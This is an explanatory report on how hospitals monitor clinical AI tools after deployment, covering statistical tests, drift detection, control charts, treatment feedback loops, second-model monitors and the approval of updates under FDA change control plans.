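Nolla's agreement allows more independent checks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company share data with outside auditors vetted by the Office, for "statistical validation" among other purposes. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, also reports the use of outside evaluators. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, writes that the new pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. For Nolla, this can only mean that humans would stop reviewing each case, because the weekly sample continues. The protection this sample gives will depend on its size. If physicians review 20 prescriptions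 a week, they will need three months without finding an error to lower the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.2%.

### Dolin's proposal for statistical tests

Utah's benchmarks lack pass marks. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues at Arizona State University (2025) argue that hospitals and makers should set such limits in advance. They describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

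They would treat monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests with known error rates. Let M₀ be the tool's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance now and τ the largest drop that clinicians would tolerate. The test asks whether the data are strong enough to reject the assumption that

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

In the screening clinic, M could be sensitivity and τ five percentage points. Choosing τ means choosing the smallest change worth detecting, and having to write this choice down is probably the most valuable part of the proposal for an ordinary hospital.

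However, the test starts from the assumption that the tool is working well, so a small audit will nearly always "pass". A hospital that checked 500 random negatives a month, with the trigger of three misses, would fail to detect a fall to 80% sensitivity nine times out of ten. Anyone who reports a passed test should therefore also report how likely the test was to detect the decline that matters.

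A hospital could reverse the burden of proof for an autonomous tool, letting it continue alone only if the audit ruled out a fall in sensitivity to 80%. The MASAI trial was similarly designed to exclude a 20% rise in interval cancers. In the enriched three-month sample, the tool would pass with 15 or fewer misses, and a tool that still had 90% sensitivity would pass 86% of the time. With 1,500 random checks, the tool would pass only if there were no misses, and the same tool would pass 19% of the time.

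Labels, the confirmed answers that auditors have to produce case by case, are scarce. Dolin and colleagues propose working in stages so that fewer are needed. Software first tests whether the data have changed since deployment. If they have, the hospital collects labels and tests whether performance has fallen. If it has, the hospital looks for the groups of patients most affected and concentrates further labelling on them. Dolin and colleagues also suggest active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases whose labels would be most informative, and sequential testing, in which auditors stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

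Whether a hospital can detect a change without labelled cases depends on what has changed. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to disease stays the same, as when younger patients start to attend. A test can detect this by comparing new inputs with old ones, without labels. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but their relationship to disease changes, perhaps because doctors have adopted a new definition of the disease. Detecting this requires labels, so a hospital that checks cases only after its inputs change could miss it. The hospital therefore has to keep labelling a small random sample of cases even when the inputs look stable.

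Dolin and colleagues make their proposal in a position paper and leave much of the method to future research. They list as an open problem how to choose a test for complex data such as images, because tests can lose power when each case has thousands of features. They also cover only tools that predict or diagnose, not generative AI of the kind Doctronic uses. But the stage that needs no labels requires little human effort, and a hospital could run it automatically every night.

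## Automatic monitoring between human reviews

Software can check an AI tool every night, while auditors may draw a sample once a month and then wait weeks for biopsy results. But the nightly check usually has no correct answers to compare the tool's output against, so it can detect that something has changed, but people have to find out whether the change harms patients.

### What software can monitor without the true answers

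The easiest thing to monitor is what goes into the tool, such as the number of scans, their brightness, the patients' ages and the scanner's software version. In Aberdeen, the image files recorded each upgrade to the mammography machines, so a simple program that read those files could have alerted staff the same day.

Software can also compare the tool's recent outputs with those from a reference period. A common measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the share of outputs in each category during the reference period, Q the shares this week, and M the average of P and Q. Then

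JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/M(x))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, at most 1. If a tool used to flag 10% of scans and now flags 20%, the divergence is about 0.014. If it now flags 50%, the divergence is about 0.15. A hospital therefore has to base its alarm threshold on the tool's normal variation. A fall from 20% to 10% also gives 0.014, so staff have to look at the flags themselves as well.

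Many tools calculate a confidence for each answer. If these figures were reliable, 1,000 answers with an average confidence of 92% would include about 920 correct ones. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so researchers first adjust the figures using cases with known answers. A single adjustment works badly when a disease is rare, because a tool can be overconfident about healthy patients and underconfident about ill ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the figures for each category separately, which lets them estimate sensitivity as well as accuracy. They tested the method in 6,572 settings, and in real-world classification tasks it reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods. However, the method needs the tool's raw scores, and Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated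 Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, point out that commercial radiology products do not give hospitals access to their internal workings.

Another approach reuses old cases with known answers. Suppose a tool is correct for 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones, and each group makes up half of all patients. Its overall accuracy is 87.5%. If the share of younger patients falls to 20%, staff can estimate without new biopsies that accuracy has dropped to 83%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that such methods usually assume an unchanged relationship between the inputs and the true answers, so concept drift could make the estimate wrong.

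Finally, software can compare the tool's output with clinicians' reports. The reports are a quick substitute for the true answer, but they are not independent of the tool. Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, warn that clinicians may adjust their reports to match the AI. If a radiologist accepts a wrong mark, the software counts the error as a success because the report and the tool agree. Scans that a rule-out tool clears have no radiologist's report to compare.

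### Control charts

An unusual figure in a single week may be due to chance. A control chart plots the figure over time with limits that mark its normal range, and software raises an alarm when the figure crosses a limit. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the aim as keeping false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting important changes as quickly as possible.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up deviations that would each look harmless:

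S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is how far the figure for week t is above normal, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and S_t is a running total that starts at zero and never falls below zero. The software raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit, h. A common choice for k is half the change worth detecting.

Suppose a tool analyses 1,000 scans a week and normally flags 100. Chance typically moves that number by nine or ten. The hospital wants to detect a lasting rise to 110, so it sets k at 5, and it sets h at 40.

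| Week | Flags | x_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 104 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | 108 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 115 | 15 | 20 |
| 6 | 106 | 6 | 21 |
| 7 | 117 | 17 | 33 |
| 8 | 114 | 14 | 42 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in week 8, although no week had more than 117 flags. A simpler chart that raises an alarm only when a single week is three standard deviations above normal would need 129 flags in a week. If the average rises to 110 flags a week and stays there, the CUSUM takes about 8 weeks on average to raise an alarm, and the simpler chart takes about 30. If nothing is wrong, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every nine years.

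The hospital would need a second chart to detect a fall in flags. It could also chart the errors that auditors find in their samples, if the true answers arrive soon enough. In breast screening they usually arrive too late, so *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* describes ordinary control charts as unsuitable there and instead compares the tool's results with a known reference distribution.

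False alarms add up when a hospital has many tools. The Mayo Clinic had 17 imaging tools of its own. If software tested three figures for each tool every week, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, staff would have to investigate about 130 false alarms a year.

### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

Early studies mostly measured whether software could detect a change, which is easier than measuring whether the change mattered. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 retinal photographs. They trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease, then simulated changes in the patients and in image quality. Their best detector was a second network trained to distinguish old photographs from new ones, which it can do better than guessing only if the photographs have changed.

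With 1,000 training images, this detector flagged a shift to lower-quality photographs in 47% of trials with 50 new photographs, 81% with 100 and all trials with 500. It hardly ever flagged a shift to female patients only, but with 30,000 training images it flagged that shift in 79% of trials.

Easily detected shifts were not always harmful. The grading network's sensitivity was 66% for both women and men, so missing the change in the ratio of women to men would have done little damage. A shift to patients with other conditions, such as cataracts, was easy to detect, but the network's sensitivity for these patients was 82%, well above average. However, sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so some changes in the ethnic mix of a clinic's patients could matter a great deal.

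Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real change, the arrival of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after it at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. Their software detected the first wave after a delay, while the classifier's average AUC across 14 findings hardly changed. The average may have hidden a decline for particular findings, since results for individual diseases were more sensitive to change in the researchers' other experiments.

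Sample size also limited what Kore and colleagues could detect. They artificially increased the proportion of men, but never detected the change with 500 X-rays, and with 4,000 they needed a 40% increase to detect it. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

A 2023 study by Venugopal and colleagues, who worked for the company CARPL.ai, applied Jensen–Shannon divergence to three commercial tools on 3,993 chest X-rays from one clinic. The main tool's month-to-month divergence was 0.05 to 0.11 until May 2020, then rose to 0.44 in June, when the pandemic reached the clinic. The other two tools showed similar jumps. The study did not measure accuracy, so the jumps could have reflected sicker patients whom all three tools diagnosed correctly. In June, two of the tools also began to agree with each other much more closely. The researchers suspected that one of the two had been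 raising too many false alarms, and that these were less noticeable once more patients were ill.

A more recent experiment directly separates detection from harm. A neural network first turns an image into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and then calculates its answers from that list. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, monitored the representation and the outputs of two public chest X-ray classifiers. They altered the images in 30 ways, for instance by blurring or rotating them. They also altered the representation directly. Some of these direct changes left every output the same, so they could not affect a patient, while others shifted the outputs by a set amount. They then repeated the experiment with two other classifiers.

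| Change | Alarms from representation | Alarms from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images, first two classifiers | 97% | 52% |
| Representation altered, outputs unchanged, first two classifiers | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Representation altered, outputs unchanged, other two classifiers | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Shifts in outputs, first two classifiers | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Larger shifts in outputs, other two classifiers | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

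On unaltered images, the false-alarm rate was 3% to 7%. With the first two classifiers, monitoring the representation revealed more of the shifts than monitoring the outputs did, but an alarm did not always mean harm. Monitoring the representation raised an alarm in 58 of the 60 tests with altered images, and these classifiers' calibration improved in 22 of the 60, so at least 20 of the improvements came with an alarm. With the other two classifiers, the larger shifts in outputs made the predicted probabilities less accurate, but monitoring the representation did not reveal any of these shifts.

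No single signal was best for every kind of harm. A change in the average predicted probability best indicated how much less accurate the probabilities had become, but it was a poor guide to losses in AUC. The image changes were artificial, and the first two classifiers did not meet the researchers' own quality standard, so the percentages are little help in estimating how often a hospital's alarms would be justified. They are still good evidence that a hospital should monitor outputs as well as inputs.

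Even when a hospital knows patients' actual outcomes, it can miss a model's failure by tracking the wrong measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* examined a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on data from the next six years. Its AUC was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 afterwards, so it still ranked patients well. But its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, a problem that monitoring the AUC alone would not have revealed.

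### From an alarm to a rollback

In their 2026 *RadioGraphics* paper, Venugopal and colleagues propose a scheme for responding to alarms. Software monitors whether the tool's inputs and outputs stay stable and how far its predictions have diverged from a baseline set when the hospital started using it. The software also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction so that, until the true answers are available, people can review the most uncertain cases first.

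If a figure crosses its threshold, an alert goes out, and more serious alerts go to more senior staff. For a brain-bleed triage tool, a brief rise in divergence on one scanner might go to an engineer, and a large rise on several scanners to the clinical lead. Staff then have to determine whether the tool has become less accurate or there is a fault in the data or in the connections between systems, because retraining the tool would not repair a broken connection. Depending on the cause, they may roll back the change or pause the tool, if possible only where the problem occurs.

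The paper illustrates this with a graph of weekly divergence for one scanner. The scanner's software is updated in week 6, and the divergence crosses the threshold in week 7. In week 8 staff investigate and pause a triage tool while they correct errors in how the images are prepared for it. They retest and reinstate the tool, and the divergence is back to normal by week 10. The caption does not name a hospital, scanner or product, or give the number of scans, so it is safer to treat the graph as an illustration than as evidence that the scheme has worked in practice.

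The Aberdeen upgrades show that the problem is real, and the Royal College of Radiologists devotes an appendix of its monitoring guidance to the effects of software and scanner updates. Pausing a triage tool is relatively easy, because radiologists can go back to reading scans in the order they arrive. A hospital that pauses an autonomous tool needs people to take over the tool's cases the same day. If the hospital no longer employs them, it may be reluctant to act on an alarm.

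### When treatment changes the outcome

Even when patients' outcomes are known, treatment may have changed them. Suppose a tool flags 100 hospital patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent deterioration in half of the 60, so 30 deteriorate. The share of flags that look correct falls from 60% to 30%. The tool seems to have got worse, even though it hasn't changed, because doctors acted on its warnings.

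Measured sensitivity falls too. If the tool also misses 20 patients who deteriorate, its sensitivity is 75% (60 of 80) before doctors act on the flags and 60% (30 of 50) afterwards. A control chart could raise an alarm even though doctors acting on the flags prevented 30 patients from deteriorating.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool as a victim of its own success. The misunderstanding becomes dangerous if engineers retrain the tool on the new records. It would then estimate similar patients' risk of deterioration at 30% instead of 60%. If doctors treated only patients with an estimated risk above 40%, these patients would lose the care that had halved their risk.

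Treatment decisions can also make a harmful tool look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. Engineers retrain the model on such cases, and its prediction for similar patients falls to 0%.

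van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a tool's AUC can rise while it harms patients. In their example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter lives but benefit more from the treatment. Suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, treated or not, compared with 40% of those with fast-growing tumours if treated and 20% if untreated. Withholding treatment from the second group widens the gap in survival from 20 percentage points to 40. The tool now separates the groups better, and 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

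The proof covers a simplified case with two groups of patients, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Here, if doctors used to treat no one and now treat only high-risk patients, a fall in AUC means the tool has helped. A hospital therefore needs to know how doctors responded to the predictions before it can interpret a change in accuracy.

One remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, but their overall error rate can be misleading because doctors tend to treat the sickest, leaving mostly low-risk patients in the untreated group. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, instead compare outcomes over time among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. If 20% of those with a predicted risk of 20% used to have the outcome and now 30% do, the tool's calibration has changed. The comparison works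 if the monitors have recorded everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, or if any hidden bias in doctors' choices stays constant.

Feng and colleagues used a CUSUM based on this idea to monitor a calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery, and the CUSUM raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. The method is slow to raise an alarm when doctors trust a tool enough to treat nearly everyone it flags, because few untreated high-risk patients remain. A trial that randomly assigns whole wards to work with or without the tool would measure its benefit more directly, but Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

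### A second AI as monitor

Another option, which the FDA has also raised, is to use AI to monitor other AI. Fang and colleagues at Stanford trained five models to detect bleeding on head CT scans and compared their results with those of an FDA-authorised detector. If all five agree with the detector, a radiologist can be more confident in its result. If most disagree, the radiologist should examine the scan without relying on the detector.

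| Five models' verdict on the detector's answer | Detector correct | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was a useful warning across 2,919 scans, but all five models agreed with the wrong answer in 138 of the detector's 592 errors (23%). Most of these scans showed very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. A hospital that relied on agreement alone would have the least reason to recheck these scans.

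When bleeding was uncommon, the models were also less useful for scans that the detector called normal. Fang and colleagues calculated the effect of having radiologists correct the errors among the scans with the least agreement. If 30% of patients had bleeding, accuracy for negative results would improve by a relative 3.4%, with false alarms in 1.1% of cases. If 5% did, it would improve by 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4% of cases. This is discouraging for rule-out tools because they mostly clear healthy people.

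Data and cost are also obstacles. Fang and colleagues trained their models on up to 18,370 CT scans, and the gains levelled off only after about 10,000. Hospitals could buy competing products instead, but makers often charge for each scan, so two additional tools might triple the bill. In *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, Carey describes another Stanford project, which aims to use one model to find disease that several commercial products have missed. If it works, a hospital may not need a separate set of models for each tool. Someone would still have to check the monitoring model against biopsies or expert readings, because a scanner upgrade that causes errors in the first AI could also cause them in the second.

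### Decisions for people

Software can automatically count outputs, update charts and send doubtful cases to a clinician. It could also pause a tool, if the hospital has agreed in advance who takes over the work. But a pause is not always safe. Switching off a sepsis alert removes its true warnings along with the false ones, and returning thousands of mammograms to two radiologists could delay every woman's result.

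People should still set the thresholds, because this means weighing missed disease against false alarms and staff time. They should also judge whether an alarm reflects harm, since a faulty scanner or an outbreak of pneumonia could cause the same rise in flags. Staff have to decide whether to retrain a tool on outcomes that its own warnings have changed, and whether to call back patients it may have wrongly cleared.

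Restarting a tool needs more evidence than pausing it. After a scanner update, engineers can bring the divergence back to zero by adjusting the images, but the tool may still miss more disease than before. Before a clinical lead lets an autonomous tool issue results again, someone should check its output on a new audit sample from the affected scanner against a reference standard.

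## Oversight of tools that adapt or are updated

An audit sample shows how well one version of a tool works. If the maker then releases a new version, or the tool keeps learning from new patients, the hospital has software that its auditors have not checked. The hospital has to decide how much it can still rely on the old evidence, and what to check before the new version affects anyone's care.

### Four kinds of change

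The most familiar change is a planned update, in which the maker retrains the tool or rewrites part of it, tests the result and sends it to hospitals with a new version number. Local tuning changes the software at one hospital only, as when health systems tuned the second version of Epic's sepsis model to their own past patients. A continuously learning tool adjusts itself as new cases arrive, and nobody decides on each adjustment. A medical product built on another company's language model can also change when that company alters the model, and the product's maker may not know.

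Planned updates to AI devices are routine. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 12 of them through the Special 510(k), a shorter process for changes to a maker's own device. The true number of updates is higher, because smaller changes often need no application.

Some makers also have a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises in advance so that they can make certain changes without a new application. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 (16.7%) of 168 devices authorised in 2024.

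These counts are hard to reconcile. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* dates 22 radiology devices with plans to 2025, and adding the 28 from 2024 already gives 50. The same review found that the FDA's database and its public summaries disagreed about 9 of 34 radiology devices, so the total may depend on which source researchers use. By any of these counts, most AI devices have no plan.

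The FDA's list does not show which tools hospitals tune locally, so it can't be used to estimate how common local tuning is. Almost no tools learn continuously. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) write in *AEGIS* that AI devices on the market are generally locked. MedTech Dive reported the same in December 2024, when the FDA issued its first final guidance on change plans.

Authorised devices built on language models are rare too, and sources disagree about whether any exist. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) said in June that the FDA did not appear to have authorised a generative AI device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025 and which uses a language model for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The disagreement may be about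 definitions, because UpDoc's chatbot follows a fixed medical protocol. Changes by model suppliers probably matter more for products that need no authorisation, such as some software that writes clinical notes.

### Why change adds to the need for review

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* points out that evidence about one version of a tool cannot automatically support a modified one. This makes auditing harder. With three months of results, the enriched audit in the screening clinic described earlier has an 85% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity to 80%. If the tool changes every month, auditors have only one month of results for each version and the chance drops to 52%, so a tool that changes more often needs larger audits.

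Retraining can also introduce errors from the training data into the tool. Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS, a system for deciding whether to release retrained models, and tested it on public sepsis records. In the last of 11 rounds, they deliberately added 25,000 records with corrupted diagnoses and measurements. The retrained model still ranked patients well, with its AUC falling only from 0.919 to 0.912, but its sensitivity fell from 82.4% to 42.8%, meaning that at its alert threshold it missed more than half of the patients with sepsis.

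Errors in the data used to update a tool are often not obvious. If radiologists accept some of a tool's wrong marks and the maker uses their reports as training labels, the tool learns its own mistakes as correct answers. Treatment also distorts the records, for example when a warning prompts treatment that prevents the predicted outcome.

A tool can also lose abilities it used to have. Hadjiiski and colleagues explain that when a neural network trains on new cases as they arrive, it tends to overwrite what it learned from earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A hospital that checks only overall performance may miss the loss. Suppose 5% of cancers are of a rare type, and retraining raises sensitivity from 90% to 92% for the common types but lowers it from 80% to 40% for the rare one. Overall sensitivity barely changes, falling from 89.5% to 89.4%.

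Copies of the same tool can come to behave differently. Ten hospitals that run one version can pool their audits and recognize a pattern in a failure that each has seen only once. But if each copy has learned from its own hospital's patients, the ten failures may have different causes, and a correction that works at one site may do harm at another.

### Does learning correct drift?

Someone who favours adaptive tools could reply that locked tools need review mainly because they drift. On this view, a tool that learns from new patients corrects its own drift, so adaptation should reduce the need for review.

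Simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) give some support for this. In one, a maker kept retraining the same model as records accumulated, and its sensitivity rose from 57.4% to about 95% by the end under every policy for approving updates. But testing delayed good updates, so sensitivity over the 40 rounds averaged 82.5% under the strictest policies, compared with 92.2% when the maker released every update untested.

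However, the original model was trained on only about 20 simulated patients, so it had a lot of room to improve. The simulation is good evidence that more data helps a poorly trained model, but it does not test whether learning corrects drift, because the population stayed the same throughout.

Another of their simulations included change over time. The proposed updates were worse than the existing model on average but looked better at certain moments. A policy designed to block bad updates let some through, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% if the maker had changed nothing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the error-rate guarantees of such policies hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Automatic checks on learning are therefore least reliable when patients or equipment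 are changing, which is when a hospital would most want the tool to learn.

A tool that keeps learning during use needs correct answers to learn from, but evidence of a missed cancer may not appear for two years. If the software treats cleared patients as healthy in the meantime, every missed cancer becomes a training example of a healthy person. The tool could then learn to flag fewer people, and the resulting drop in false alarms would look like an improvement.

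Leaving a tool alone also has risks. A hospital that never accepted an update would keep the wrong threshold after a scanner upgrade. But someone still has to compare the new version's output with a reference standard to find out whether learning has corrected a problem.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a hospital accepts any new version that is no more than 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, perhaps because it raises fewer false alarms. If ten updates in a row each lose 1.5 points, they all pass, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%. A clinic with 100 ill patients a month then misses 25 of them instead of 10.

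Feng and colleagues call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may have to be only slightly worse than the last. In their definition, a new version f′ is an acceptable replacement for f if, on every measure k,

m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k

and f′ is better than f on at least one measure. Here m_k is the score on a measure such as sensitivity, and ε_k is the loss the rule tolerates.

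They compared six policies in simulations where ε was 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the loss alternating between the two, so the tool slowly got worse on both. In the other, updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved.

| Policy | When it approves an update | Final sensitivity, slowly worsening updates | Final sensitivity, updates that rise and fall |
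|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Always | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Reset | Acceptable compared with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Acceptable compared with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Acceptable compared with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | As BAC, with more lenient tests after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |
| Fixed | Never | 78.8% | 69.7% |

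Reset did badly with worsening updates because it didn't compare them with earlier, better versions. Baseline compared updates only with the original, which in the other simulation was so weak that nearly any update passed, including ones worse than the version already in use. A hospital therefore needs to compare a new version with both the original and the best version it has had since. In the example that began at 90%, the first update, at 88.5%, would have passed a comparison with the original, and the second, at 87%, would have failed.

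Only BAC and BABR come with guarantees. An approval counts as bad if the new version is an unacceptable replacement for any version approved earlier. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals. In these simulations, the limit was 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. BABR limits the expected number of bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements, so a maker that has improved its tool gets more room for error in later tests.

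The guarantees hold when the population stays constant and the monitoring data represent it. They also allow some decline, since a version with sensitivity 4 points below that of the best one could pass if its specificity had improved. Feng and colleagues write that no such automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without blocking many good updates. They suggest that human experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle updates in between.

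### Checking and releasing a new version

A hospital or maker needs to keep the original version of a tool, its threshold and its results unchanged as a baseline for judging updates. AEGIS used the first model's sensitivity of 72.3% as a reference, allowed a loss of up to 1.5 points and set an absolute floor of 65%. In one round, contaminated training data lowered sensitivity to 70.2%, which was well above the floor but 2.1 points below the reference, so the system referred the new version to clinicians. In the next round, it approved a version with an even lower sensitivity of 69.7%. The thresholds were only illustrative, but that approval is a good reason not to let software make the final decision.

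The test set needs protection too, because a maker that keeps testing candidates on the same cases will eventually find one that does well by luck. Suppose a company tries 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on the same 200 ill patients. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 94% on average. Versions of one tool share many mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller but would still favour the maker. Hadjiiski and colleagues recommend using a test set only once, ideally, and not using the result to improve the model for another attempt. Since a hospital's scanners and patients change, the test set also needs new cases alongside the old ones.

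The new version can then run silently on current patients while the old one continues to guide their care. Experts do not have to review everyone, because only cases where the versions disagree can make one more accurate than the other. The difference in sensitivity is

(b − c)/D

where b is the number of ill patients whom only the new version flags, c the number whom only the old version flags, and D the number of ill patients altogether. Suppose the two versions disagree about 300 of 10,000 patients, and the experts find that 12 of the 300 are ill. If the new version flagged 2 of the 12 and the old one flagged 10, and about 100 patients are ill in total, the new version is about 8 points less sensitive. This comparison reveals nothing about disease that both versions miss, so the ordinary audit has to continue.

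A named clinician and someone who understands the software should then decide together whether to approve the release. They need results for the patient groups and rare diseases where worse performance would do the most harm, as well as the totals. They also need the power to refuse the release, which a hospital may lack if the maker hosts the software and updates every customer at once. The hospital should settle this in its contract with the maker.

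Releasing the new version in stages limits the damage if the tests missed something. In a network of ten sites with 100 ill patients a month each, a 10-point fall in sensitivity causes 100 extra misses a month if every site switches at once, but 10 if only one does. Three months at that site alone would cause at most 30 extra misses, and by then the enriched audit would probably have detected the fall. The other nine sites also provide a comparison. If flags drop only where the new version is running, the update is a more likely cause than a change in season or referrals.

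Rollback means returning to the previous version, which works only if someone has kept that version ready to run. A continuously learning tool has no previous version to return to unless its operator saves copies. The hospital should also record which version produced each result, so it can find the patients a faulty version cleared and have their scans read again.

Sometimes neither the updated model nor the one already in use is safe. In the AEGIS round with 25,000 corrupted records, the system rejected the new model and also raised an alarm about the one in use, which had failed on the same data. Corrupted data caused both failures here, but a hospital could face the same situation after a real change in its patients or equipment, and would then need clinicians who could take over the work.

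### A change plan in practice

In the United States, a maker that changes a device after authorisation generally has to make a new submission to the FDA. Congress allowed an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises makers to describe the changes they intend, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.

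According to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the plan has to state whether each change happens automatically or needs human involvement, and whether it is "global", meaning the same for every copy of the device. The tool's intended use has to stay the same, and a change that fails the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new submission, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the FDA wants only a limited number of changes in each plan. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for a tool to learn by itself or for its maker to replace the model at will.

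Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, is one tool that the FDA has authorised with a change plan, in 2024. It analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, before they resort to a biopsy. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses the first version.

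The plan required the new version to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. The new version also had to be non-inferior to the first, with a margin of 10 percentage points. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
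| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed, finding three more patients with the disease and raising three fewer false alarms, though these differences could easily be due to chance. The two versions gave the same result for 290 of the 300 patients, so the study is fairly good evidence that the update did not make the tool much worse on these scans.

This test is weaker evidence about patients today. Its 300 patients came from registries and trials that collected data between 2005 and 2018, and the company had tested the first version on the same patients. IMVARIA staff were among the authors. The margin of 10 percentage points was also wide, because the first version found only 34 of the 83 patients. A loss that large would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it had found. The fixed target of 30% would eventually stop a series of such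 losses, but a hospital might want to stop them much earlier.

To prevent one form of gradual decline, the FDA doesn't let a company use an unreviewed update as the standard for its next product. A company seeking 510(k) clearance by comparison with an older device that had a change plan must use the version the FDA reviewed, from before any changes were made under that plan, as The FDA Group explains.

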